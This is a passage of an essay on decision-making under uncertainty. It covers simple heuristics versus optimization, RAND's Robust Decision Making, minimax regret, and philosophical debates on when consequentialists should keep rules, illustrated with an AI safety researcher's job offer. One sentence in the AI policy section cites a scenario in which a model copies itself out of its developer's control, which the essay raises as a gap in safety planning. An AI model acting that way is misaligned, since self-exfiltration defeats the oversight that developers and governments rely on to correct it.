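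Popular accounts turned the larger figure into a claim that optimization needs 500 years of data. Collins notes in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind this claim is messier than that. The amount of data needed depends heavily on how much better the best portfolio really is. If S were 0.40 and E were 0.20, which is about what the stock-sector data suggest, 25 assets would need only 25 ÷ 0.12, or 208 months. That is about 17 years, which is still longer than the ten years of data the models had.

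Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again no model won everywhere, but the optimizers had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than equal division in 19 of 72 comparisons, compared with 5 in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti think more turbulent markets may explain the change. They also estimated the models from all the earlier data instead of only the last ten years. In a dataset of industries going back to 1982, this raised the Sharpe ratio of Markowitz's method from 0.06 to 0.39, well above the 0.22 of equal division. In the stock-sector data, which went back only to 2002, Markowitz's method still did worse than equal division.

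Defenders of optimization say that these tests used bad inputs. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the practice of estimating expected returns from short, recent samples, which often gives implausible figures. When they used longer samples, or even crude but plausible assumptions, optimized portfolios beat equally divided ones. Their 2025 restatement, also titled *In Defense of Optimization*, adds that equal division treats all information about returns and risks as worthless. Two of the three hold senior positions at a research arm of State Street, an investment firm, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. But DeMiguel and colleagues also blame the estimates of expected returns, and say that they used equal division as a benchmark and do not recommend it. Some of the best models in their test ignored expected returns and used only the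 risks.

Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, 2019) add that an investor with even modest forecasting ability gains substantially from optimizing. This is probably right, but it can be hard to know whether one has that ability. An investor can check her past forecasts, while someone new to a problem has to guess.

### Predicting flu from a single number

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. Flu had come in winter in those years, and the model missed the swine flu outbreak of summer 2009. Google made the model more complex, with about 160 variables, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more revisions, Google shut it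 down in 2015.

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested a rule that uses one data point. It predicts that the share of visits that are for flu this week will equal the latest weekly figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google's model by 0.38. The rule lagged every rise and fall, but only by a week.

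A fairer test uses only the figures the CDC first published, because it later revises them. In that test, the rule's average error was 0.27 points and Google's was 0.42. A regression that adjusts last week's figure with two fitted numbers had an error of 0.24, slightly better than the rule. Last week's figure is evidently very informative. Google did worse because it fitted a large model to a pattern that changed, and perhaps also because news coverage led healthy people to search for flu.

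Simplicity alone does not explain the result either. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried another rule that uses a single number, the figure for the same week a year earlier. Its average error was 0.73 points, almost twice that of Google's model.

### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude from such results that people sometimes gain nothing from a complex strategy, even if it takes no extra time or effort. Parpart and colleagues disagree with this explanation. They think that ignoring information is rarely if ever best, and that heuristics do well because they are a crude way of using prior knowledge.

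Their argument starts from ridge regression, in which the analyst chooses the weights that minimise

squared error on known cases + θ × sum of the squared weights

With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the penalty on large weights pulls all the weights towards zero, but a comparison between two cities depends only on the weights' relative sizes. Parpart and colleagues prove that if the analyst fixes in advance which way each cue points, the weights become equal as θ goes to infinity, and the method turns into tallying. In Bayesian terms, θ is the strength of a prior, and tallying corresponds to a prior belief that all cues matter equally, held so strongly that no evidence could change it. A related model, which penalises information about the overlap between cues, turns into take-the-best as θ goes to infinity.

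They then tried every strength of prior on the 20 datasets that had made the heuristics famous. They trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on every dataset and at every sample size.

The foundation's two grant officers could apply this by predicting halfway between the fixed guess and the average. With four past projects on file, the halfway prediction has a bias of 1 month and a variance of 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, so its total error is 36 + 1 + 2.25 = 39.25, compared with 40 for the fixed guess and 45 for the average. They don't have to choose the weights precisely, because any weight on the average up to about 60% improves on the fixed guess. The halfway prediction would do worse than the fixed guess only if that guess were within about 1.7 months of the true average.

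This is a good reason to doubt that discarding information helps in itself, but a weaker reason to stop using heuristics. Parpart and colleagues could see which strength of prior was best because they had the answers to score the predictions against. An analyst without the answers has to choose the strength herself, which is the same difficulty the researcher had when she tried to shrink her estimate of the job's value. A heuristic makes that choice for her by setting an extreme strength, which may or may not suit the problem.

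Their simulations also showed that ordinary regression predicted better than tallying when they gave both methods the direction of each cue in advance. In the earlier tests, regression had to learn the directions from small samples and sometimes got them wrong.

### The conditions that favour simple rules

Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex forecasting models had, on average, 27% more error than simple ones. The results vary with the environment, so this average is a poor guide to any particular case.

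Simple rules do best when people have little data relative to the number of quantities they would need to estimate. Early research on tallying suggested that it does well when there are no more than about ten past cases for each cue, the cues overlap, and the best-fitting regression explains at most half of the variation in the outcome. Noise has much the same effect as a shortage of data because each case then provides less information.

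Change also favours simple rules, for a similar reason. Even plentiful data can mislead if it predates the change. The writer William Sherden found in 1998 that economists' forecasts were more accurate than simple rules for stable quantities such as government spending, less accurate for volatile ones such as interest rates, and about equally accurate for economic growth. But a simple rule needs updating as conditions change. The flu rule worked because it replaced its only number every week. The researcher wrote her rule against working for a frontier developer two years ago and included no way to update it, so the flu study gives her little reason to trust it.

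Ignoring most of the cues is safest when a few of them dominate. If four cues have true weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each outweighs all the later ones combined, so someone who stops at the first cue that separates the options gives the same answer as someone who adds up all four. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 3, any two of the weaker cues outweigh the strongest, so stopping early ignores much of the relevant information. Some managers use one cue and treat customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. In tests at an airline and a clothing company, this rule made fewer mistakes than a standard statistical model (23% against 27%, and 17% against 25%), and the two tied at an online CD shop.

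All of these tests also needed outcomes that somebody could score. Without them, nobody can calculate a cue's validity or notice that a rule has stopped working, and experts' hunches suffer from the same lack of feedback. People who don't know how to order their cues can partly make up for it by looking until two cues point to the same option, but they still have to know which way each cue points. A large safety team might mean that a company will listen to the researcher, or that it wants to look responsible, and she has no scored cases from which to learn which is true.

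## What does robust decision-making advise when nobody trusts the probabilities?

Water agencies have no scored cases for their biggest decisions either. A 25-year plan depends on the future climate, and the agency will have spent the money before anyone can score the plan. Around 2000, analysts at RAND developed a method for such decisions called Robust Decision Making (RDM). *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as a way to use computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

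Analysts usually agree on the probabilities first and then work out which option is best. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) argues that when predictions are poor, people either dispute the forecast and never get to the decision, or trust the forecast and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Robust decision-making instead starts with a plan that somebody already favours and looks for the futures in which it fails. People who disagree about how likely those futures are can still agree that the plan would fail in them.

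### Testing a water plan in 200 futures

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California, planned to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The agency had not considered climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped it test the plan again.

The analysts and the agency first framed the decision by agreeing on the goals, the options and six uncertainties, which covered the future climate, the cost of imported water and whether the agency could meet its own recycling targets. They counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

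Next, the analysts used a computer model to test the plan in 200 futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

They then looked for what the failures had in common. The plan failed only when three conditions occurred together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

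In the fourth step, the analysts revised the plan. They kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap exceeded a preset size. This change alone reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30.

Finally, they compared the trade-offs. Starting with every improvement they had considered would have removed almost all the failures, but that plan was the hardest to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive plan with some extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 futures. Most of the gain therefore came from the checks every five years, and the extra projects added little.

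These counts are not probabilities. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures has a 60% chance of failing only if all 200 are equally likely, which the analysis doesn't require anyone to assume. The counts also come entirely from the model, so they don't show that the revised plan has worked better in practice.

RDM can also identify the assumption behind a disagreement. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 it debated whether renewing the promise would cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities over thousands of runs and found that the answer depended mainly on two, the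 chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any share other than zero, and Congress renewed the programme.

### A regret table for a funder

RDM analysts often score a strategy by its regret, the gap between its result in a given future and the best option's result in that same future. For example, suppose a funder can spend her AI safety budget on training new researchers (A), on testing models that companies are about to release (B), or on a split between the two (C). Training works well if AI progress is slow, because the researchers have time to do useful work, while testing works well if progress is fast.

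| Strategy | Value if slow | Value if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: training | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B: testing | 2 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C: split | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The minimax regret rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is C, which the funder can find without any probabilities.

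She can check how much she would lose by ignoring them. If p is the probability of slow progress, the expected values are:

EV(A) = 10p
EV(B) = 2p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 7p
EV(C) = 7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p

C is better than B when p is above 0.375 and better than A when p is below 0.667. Two advisers who put the probability of slow progress at 40% and 65% therefore don't need to agree on it, since both should recommend the split. An adviser who puts it at 80% would prefer A, which has an expected value of 8 compared with 6.8 for C.

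The split does so well in expectation because of diminishing returns. The funder pays for the best projects of each kind first, so half the budget buys more than half the benefit. If half the budget bought exactly half the benefit, C would be worth 6 in slow progress and 4.5 in fast. C would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 4.5, but its expected value would never exceed both A's and B's. So minimax regret favours hedging even when hedging has no advantage on average.

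Suppose a colleague points out a third future that the funder overlooked. Progress is fast, and the government appoints one large outside group to test every new model. A fully funded testing team would get the job, so B is worth 12. A team on half the budget would be too small for the job and the companies would stop listening to it, so C is worth only 3. A is worth 2. The regrets in this future are 10 for A, 0 for B and 9 for C. The largest regrets across all three futures are then 10 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C, so the rule now picks B.

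The funder has not learned that this future is likely. If she considers slow and fast progress equally likely, C keeps the highest expected value until the third future's probability exceeds 10%. Minimax regret switches to B as soon as someone adds the third future to the list, even if its probability is one in a million. Whoever writes the list therefore strongly influences the answer. Expected value is less sensitive to far-fetched additions but, like minimax regret, gives no weight to a future missing from the list.

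Using hundreds of futures makes such an oversight less likely, but running a model 200 times with different values for six quantities will not reveal the effect of a seventh that nobody included.

### Choosing what is good enough

RDM analysts seldom apply minimax regret strictly, because a single extreme future can then determine the choice. They usually look for a strategy that performs acceptably in as many futures as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call a norm of this kind robust satisficing. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

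In the original table, suppose the funder's best guess is that slow progress has a probability of 0.7. A then has an expected value of 7, compared with 6.7 for C. But if an expected value of 6 is good enough, A falls short when the true probability is below 0.6, while C is worth at least 6 whatever the probability is. Under robust satisficing, she would choose C, giving up 0.3 in expected value for that protection.

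In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) think this norm appeals mainly because of a worry about advice like Broome's to do one's best with probabilities. The worry is that the policy that looks best on someone's best guess at the probabilities may be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out.

That explains why a funder might want robustness, but not why she should settle for "good enough". She could instead pick the option that is best under the widest range of probabilities, as the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two approaches to voting systems, with each possible probability as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter backs its favourite. If every value of p between 0 and 1 gets one vote, B wins with 37.5%, A gets 33% and C gets 29%. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option that is good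 enough. With a threshold of 6, C gets 100% approval, B gets 43% and A gets 40%.

The first system is vulnerable to vote-splitting. If the funder listed two nearly identical versions of B, they would split B's votes and A would win, even though A had not improved. Approval voting avoids this as long as the threshold is fixed.

RDM's usual threshold is a level of regret, so it changes with the options available. Suppose the funder considers a crash programme, D, worth 18 if progress is fast and −5 if it is slow. With only the original two futures, the largest regrets become 18 for A, 9 for B, 12 for C and 15 for D. Adding D makes minimax regret switch from C to B, even though the funder will reject D. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute standard, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the planet uninhabitable,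 every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

A future in which every plan does equally badly would not affect the choice under either standard. But a fixed threshold would show that all the plans fail, which might prompt someone to look for a better one.

The funder still has to choose the threshold, and that choice can determine which option is favoured. In the table with three futures, C is worth at least 3 in all of them and B in only two, so a threshold of 3 favours C. A threshold of 8 favours B, which meets it in two futures, while C meets it in none.

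### Do the probabilities come back in?

Expected-utility theorists suspect that robust satisficing implicitly relies on probabilities. With three futures and a threshold of 5, B and C tie because each passes in two. If the funder splits slow progress into two futures, one with a chip shortage and one with strict regulation, C wins three to two, but B wins if she splits the third future instead. Counting futures gives each one the same weight, just as assigning them equal probabilities would, so the total weight on slow progress depends on how many futures she divides it into.

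Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection is hard to escape when analysts count futures. They see more hope when analysts count probability assignments, as in the voting example. Savage objected to that too, arguing that someone who is 50% confident that the right probability is 0.4 and 50% confident that it is 0.8 has a probability of 0.6 and may as well use it. A possible reply is that her evidence may support the whole range and nothing more precise. No single number in the range would then be the correct probability, so a weight on part of the range would not be a degree of confidence that the correct one lies there. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They also note that RDM's developers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one.

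Broome raises a simpler objection, that people should just maximise expected utility. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad answers by distinguishing a criterion of right from a decision procedure. An agency may be more likely to find the policy with the highest expected utility by using RDM than by calculating. He regards RDM and similar methods as institutional heuristics that leave out a lot of information and draw only some of the conclusions that the rest would allow. He adds that a probability model good enough to compete with them would be enormously expensive, and that reputable consultants often refuse to build one when uncertainty is this deep.

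This is a good answer in principle, but it makes RDM's value depend on how well RDM works. People have tested take-the-best and equal division on thousands of known outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen with RDM, and that existing studies measure how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them. The failures of forecasting don't show that RDM works, because they would equally support other alternatives to forecasting.

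Much of what the water agency learned would also be useful to someone who maximises expected utility. She would want to know which three conditions make the plan fail, and then estimate how likely they are to occur together. RDM's developers accept that people should optimise when the risks are well defined. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the analysis has identified the important assumptions but nobody can put a credible probability on them.

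### Robust plans are seldom simple

Although Thorstad calls RDM a heuristic, it has little in common with checking one cue and stopping. It takes modellers, software and long consultations, and he thinks it is unsuitable for low-stakes choices or for people who lack the skills to use it. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study, for example, in which David Robalino and Lempert tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures and found that combining them was preferable when serious climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately likely.

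The policies they tested were not simple either. The tax rose every year, but went back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology reached a set market share, or if it had not reached a lower share after a set number of years.

Some companies do use simple, firm rules. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* mentions that Cisco, the network equipment maker, would buy a company only if it had at most 75 employees and at least 75% of them were engineers. A manager can apply this rule in minutes, but it suits one firm's acquisitions, and nobody chose it by testing it against hundreds of possible futures.

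RDM therefore supports firm rules less than one might expect from a method built on distrust of prediction. In the water case, the fixed 25-year schedule was fragile, and allowing it to change removed three quarters of the failures. A firm rule could still turn out to be robust, but it would have to pass the same tests as any other strategy, and its simplicity would not count in its favor.

RDM also does not recommend recalculating everything at each decision. The agency committed to a rule with conditions for changing course, choosing in advance what to monitor (a signpost) and how large a gap would make it act (a trigger).

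### AI policy has the idea but not the simulations

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of an AI policy, which would test strategies across many simulated futures, though several authors have recommended parts of the approach.

The closest thing to a stress test of AI safety plans is a proposal in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and barely cover how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, the policies don't cover a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned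 responses to such scenarios in advance, so that officials could look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) advise governments to use forecasts of human-level AI to build scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". They add that plans for difficult scenarios often work well in easier ones. This may be true of emergency planning, but it doesn't always hold. In the funder's table, preparing only for fast progress earns her 2 out of a possible 10 if progress is slow. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its long-term options open. Girven describes two-hour exercises in which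 participants respond to an imagined AI crisis to prepare for such events, not to predict them. Participants can notice things that no modeller would have included, but they can only get through a few futures.

The lack of simulations is probably due in part to AI strategy being harder to model than a water system. Analysts already had software for modelling water systems, and they could enter the agency's uncertainties as numbers, such as a 10% drop in rainfall. For AI, people also disagree about the model itself, including whether safety staff restrain a company or just make it look respectable. RDM allows analysts to test a strategy in several models, but someone has to think of each model and write it, and thousands of runs could make analysts wrongly believe they had covered everything.

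The researcher with the job offer can go through the same steps on paper, without a simulation. Her rule against working for a frontier developer does the most harm if the company would listen to her and no equally good candidate would take the post. She can ask former employees whether the company would listen, and ask the hiring manager about the other candidates. She can also look for an option that would be acceptable whether or not these conditions hold, such as a one-year contract with her university post held open.

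## Can someone who cares about consequences justify keeping a rule that the calculation says to break?

Suppose the researcher makes her enquiries and learns from former employees that the company listens to its safety staff. She also learns that the other candidates are weak and that the university will hold her post open for a year. Her calculation now clearly favours accepting the job, but her rule is still to refuse. She adopted the rule only because she expected it to lead to better consequences, so it is hard to see why she should keep it when breaking it would do more good.

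Bales's distinction between a criterion of right and a decision procedure explains why a consequentialist, who thinks consequences alone determine what is right, might follow a rule instead of calculating. It doesn't yet explain why the researcher should follow her rule after calculating and getting a different answer.

### Smart's charge of rule worship

The best-known argument against keeping the rule is in Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). Smart was a utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who counts only welfare. He imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. Someone who is in a hurry, or who might be biased, should follow it. But suppose she has had time to work out the consequences, has perfect faith in her own impartiality and knows that this case is one of the 1%. The only reason to follow the rule was its good results, and here breaking it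 has better ones. If she keeps it anyway, she allows avoidable misery for the sake of the rule, which Smart calls "superstitious rule-worship".

John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which saves sailors from doing the astronomy themselves. Smart replies that the almanac always agrees with the full calculation, while moral rules have exceptions. If the almanac were right only 99% of the time, a sailor who had done the full calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to follow the almanac instead. Smart also rejects the argument that keeping the rule is justified because it belongs to a class of acts that usually turn out best, which he likens to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers have.

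The argument depends on the sailor being sure of his calculation. Smart concedes that if mistakes in the calculation were likely enough, the sailor might do better to trust the almanac, and that a utilitarian who suspects herself of bias might likewise do better to follow the rule. His example is an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children.

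### When the calculation may be wrong

Hare made this kind of unreliability central to his moral theory. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) separates two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people use simple principles such as "keep your promises", which they have learned well enough to apply under stress. At the critical level, they consider the case in full detail and choose what is best for everyone affected, as a utilitarian would. They need critical thinking when their principles conflict, or when a new situation may not fit any of them. But someone who used it for everything would be like a driver who had to work out at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

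Hare adds that people "cook" their critical thinking to suit themselves. A man who lies to get out of trouble easily persuades himself that the lie helps him a lot and does others little harm. Firm dispositions protect him from this. Hare still thinks people should sometimes act against them. He imagines smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He would be certain that he ought to lie but would feel guilty anyway, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He dislikes the term "rule of thumb" because an engineer can depart from one without guilt. On Hare's view, the researcher could take the job if she had honestly thought it through at the critical level, but she should expect to feel uneasy.

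A remark Hare made in 1950 also counts against her rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought it harder to decide never to lie than to decide about one particular lie, because the general decision covers countless situations whose details are unknown. When the researcher wrote her rule two years ago, nobody was tempting her with a salary, but she knew much less about this company than she does now.

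Psychologists have argued over whether calculation is less reliable than moral rules. Much of their research treats following a rule at the expense of better consequences as a mistake. *Moral rules* (2011), a blog post that defends this research, gives the example of people who oppose a vaccine even though harm from its side effects is much less likely than harm from the disease. But in *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010), Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued that calculation looks better in these experiments partly because the experimenters make closed-world assumptions, which settle in advance what information is relevant.

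In the footbridge problem, for example, a participant can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path. She has to assume that the man's body will stop the trolley, that the five will otherwise die, and that her action will have no other effects. On those assumptions, pushing him saves four lives on balance. On a real bridge she couldn't be sure of any of this, and a rule against pushing people off bridges would probably serve her better than the calculation.

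The journal published three replies. Barry Schwartz, who also worked on robust satisficing, argued in *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010) that closed-world assumptions virtually never hold, and that without them cost-benefit analysis "often substitutes counting for thinking". Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell suggested in *Situated Social Identities Constrain Morally Defensible Choices* (2010) that most people in these experiments mainly want a judgment they can easily defend to others. The researcher might like her rule partly for that reason, since "I don't work for those companies" is easier to explain to other people than a calculation.

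Max Bazerman and Joshua Greene defended calculation in *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010). They said that a good analyst already counts fairness, precedents and side effects, and that nobody had shown that moral rules generally lead to better outcomes than careful analysis. They described an experiment about a company with an unprofitable cancer drug priced at $3 a pill. The company could raise the price to $9, or sell the drug to another firm knowing that it would charge $15. People who saw only one of the options judged the company more harshly for raising the price. Those who compared the two thought selling the drug was worse. Bazerman and Greene concluded that people overuse moral rules when they look at one option at a time.

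Bennis, Medin and Bartels, in *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes*, answered that nobody had shown calculation to be generally better either, and that a complete and unbiased analysis is impossible. They added that some ways of deciding draw on lessons from natural selection, culture and personal experience, and that an analyst often can't see the drawbacks and benefits behind those lessons. They don't think rules are always better, and they want psychologists to study which method suits which setting. Neither side had a fair test on real moral decisions. Such a test would be hard to design because people would first have to agree on what counts as a good outcome. The point about accumulated experience supports an old rule like "don't lie" much more than a two-year-old rule about AI companies.

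### Naive and prudent utilitarians

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, a prominent funder of AI safety work, had described his aims in utilitarian terms and was later convicted of fraud. The philosopher Richard Chappell argued that month that utilitarianism, properly applied, does not recommend such crimes. He contrasted naive utilitarians, who break a rule whenever a rough calculation favours it, with prudent ones, who allow for how often such calculations are wrong. Both have the same goal, but prudent utilitarians pursue it like an archer who aims to one side on a windy day because an arrow aimed straight at the target would miss.

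The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* distinguishes two meanings of "naive". The word can describe someone who thinks she should always be trying to do what consequentialism requires, or someone who overlooks indirect effects such as a loss of trust. Chappell is mainly worried about acting on crude calculations. He thinks most people who believe they have found a rare exception are mistaken, so a rough estimate in favour of theft does not show that theft has a positive expected value. If he is right, the full calculation favours the rule, and the prudent utilitarian who keeps it is not going against the calculation. This avoids Smart's charge but doesn't answer it, since Smart was asking about someone whose calculation is already complete.

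Enormous stakes multiply the harm from a scandal as well as the benefit of stolen money, so they don't by themselves justify stealing. Some of Chappell's readers thought such stakes would override his caution, and Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate does put spending $100 on the long-term future on a par with saving a trillion lives. But suppose a thief would gain $10 million for AI safety if he got away with it, and would cost the field $200 million in donations if he didn't. Theft then raises expected funding only if his chance of getting away with it is above about 95%, however many lives each dollar saves. He would have to estimate that chance to within a few percentage points, and someone planning a theft is badly placed to do so.

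One critic objects that people can come to use the phrase "naive consequentialism" to stop thinking. He imagines someone who believes that AI may well cause human extinction but has failed to persuade the public. A friend convinces her that the best way to slow AI down would be to publish alarming articles about its water and electricity use, though she finds those arguments misleading. She has almost nothing to gain personally, and she would no longer see herself as truthful. Her bias probably runs against breaking the rule against misleading people, so she can't dismiss the idea just by saying that people always find excuses for breaking rules. She has to consider her biases in both directions, and how bad it would be to be wrong in each.

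The critic is right about bias, and his point applies to the researcher too. The salary biases her towards the job, but the admiration of friends who oppose the company biases her against it. His example is less convincing as a case for dishonesty. The writer may be desperate enough to overestimate how much her articles would slow AI down. If readers found out that she didn't believe her own articles, they would have good reason to doubt her warnings about extinction too. So whether she should ever make an exception depends on how well she can recognise a real one, which depends only partly on her motives.

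### When the calculation is right

In Smart's harder case, the calculation is correct and breaking the rule would do more good. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes a sophisticated consequentialist, who wants to lead the life with the best consequences but isn't committed to calculating along the way. Sometimes calculating would lead to a worse result. A timid employee, for example, may know that he will lose his nerve if he stops to deliberate about asking for a raise.

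Railton's main example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and usually sees her every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He knows that the fare could have helped to pay for a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would have done more good. Suppose donating the fare would do 10 units of good and the visit does 4. A less devoted Juan would do 6 more units of good on each of these weekends. But if he also became cynical and did 200 fewer units of good in the rest of his life, he would need at least 34 of these weekends to make up the difference.

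Railton concludes that the trip was wrong but that Juan should have the kind of character that leads him to make it. He finds a way to avoid this awkward verdict in Adams's *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), on which people have a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand of them, so Juan's trip could be right. Railton rejects this view because he thinks the most useful conscience will sometimes demand a wrong act.

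Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that if everyone always tried to do whatever was best, the results might be worse, partly because people would have to lose the strong affections that make much of life good. A moral theory can therefore imply that people should not always try to follow it, and Parfit did not think this makes the theory false. He imagined a mother, Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing, because Clare acts wrongly but from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose.

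Railton and Parfit therefore accept part of Smart's charge. They can justify having the rule and excuse someone who keeps it, but they still say that person did the wrong thing. This gives the researcher little help when she has to decide on the offer. Railton assumes that staying home once would not change Juan's character, and that Juan could do it if he tried. If the researcher could likewise take this one job and remain just as resistant to later offers, the argument about character would give her no reason to refuse.

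Often, though, an exception does change what happens later. If the researcher reconsiders the rule in every case, it no longer works as a rule, and the company has a reason to keep improving its offer. One exception may also make the next one easier for the researcher. Railton allows that an exception may not be right after all if it alone would completely destroy a valuable disposition.

Smart would add these effects to the calculation, and he designed an example in which they hardly arise. A man on a desert island promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue he realises that a hospital could do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart thinks the man should give it to the hospital, though Smart admits that he would probably keep the promise himself. So the argument about reopening works well for public rules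 that other people rely on and for private ones that erode easily, but it is weak for a secret exception that would change nothing else. The researcher's exception would be public, but her rule matters less to other people than a promise would, because nobody has made plans that depend on her refusal.

### Changing the criterion

Brad Hooker goes further and says that keeping the rule can be right even when breaking it would do more good. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he defends rule consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences if nearly everyone accepted it. Those consequences include the burden of teaching the code. Under such a code, it is wrong to break a promise in order to do slightly more good, even if the calculation is correct.

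Smart suggests that a view of this kind might turn out to be the same as ordinary utilitarianism, since the code could include the rule "do whatever has the best results". Hooker answers that a code built around that rule would take a lot of effort to teach, and that people would often misapply it and find it harder to trust one another. Railton objects that following an ideal code could be disastrous in a world where most people don't follow it. Hooker therefore includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules.

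That exception is sensible for promises about picnics but causes trouble in AI safety. Someone who thinks that each job choice slightly changes the chance of human extinction could invoke it all the time. She would need to decide how large a change in risk counts as preventing a disaster, which brings back much of the calculation.

Hooker also denies that his view rests on a prior commitment to doing as much good as possible. He defends it mainly by arguing that it fits people's considered moral convictions better than its rivals do. This is a coherent reply to the charge of rule worship, but the researcher can't use it if her only reason for her rule is that it leads to better consequences.

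### Rational procedures and rational choices

Someone who cares about consequences may still be able to defend the way she decides. Thorstad and Mogensen use Herbert Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns what to do, and procedural rationality, which concerns how to decide what to do. They think people who are clueless about the long-term effects of their options often know quite well how they ought to decide. For example, someone with $500 to give away should hand the decision to an organisation with more time and expertise if she can, and otherwise do a little research herself.

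Thorstad and Mogensen argue that a procedure can be irrational even when it produces a rational choice. In their example, Frank buys shares in a company because mysterious voices tell him to. The shares happen to be the best investment on the evidence he has, so his choice is substantively rational, but the way he made it is irrational.

They also reject the idea that a procedure is rational whenever it would be rational to adopt it. In a case they borrow from Parfit, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. If the man could make himself temporarily insane, he should, because threats would no longer work on him and the robber would have no reason to fear him as a witness. What he does while insane is still irrational, even though it was rational to make himself insane.

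These examples show that two ways of reducing procedural rationality to substantive rationality fail, and Thorstad and Mogensen only conjecture that the others do too. A more promising reduction would judge a procedure by how well it usually works for people with similar evidence. Frank's voices would fail by that standard, and so would madness, unless one counted only cases of armed robbery. Thorstad and Mogensen defend heuristics in a similar way, by pointing to better predictions and lower effort.

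The distinction allows the researcher to say she decided well even if the job would have done more good. She could decide, for example, never to accept an offer within a month of receiving it, without knowing whether any particular offer is worth taking. The distinction helps her less once she has finished a calculation she has good reason to trust. She would then need a reason to ignore the calculation, and if she cares only about consequences, the reason would have to be that people who ignore such calculations get better results.

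## How good must a person be at spotting exceptions before judgement beats a rule?

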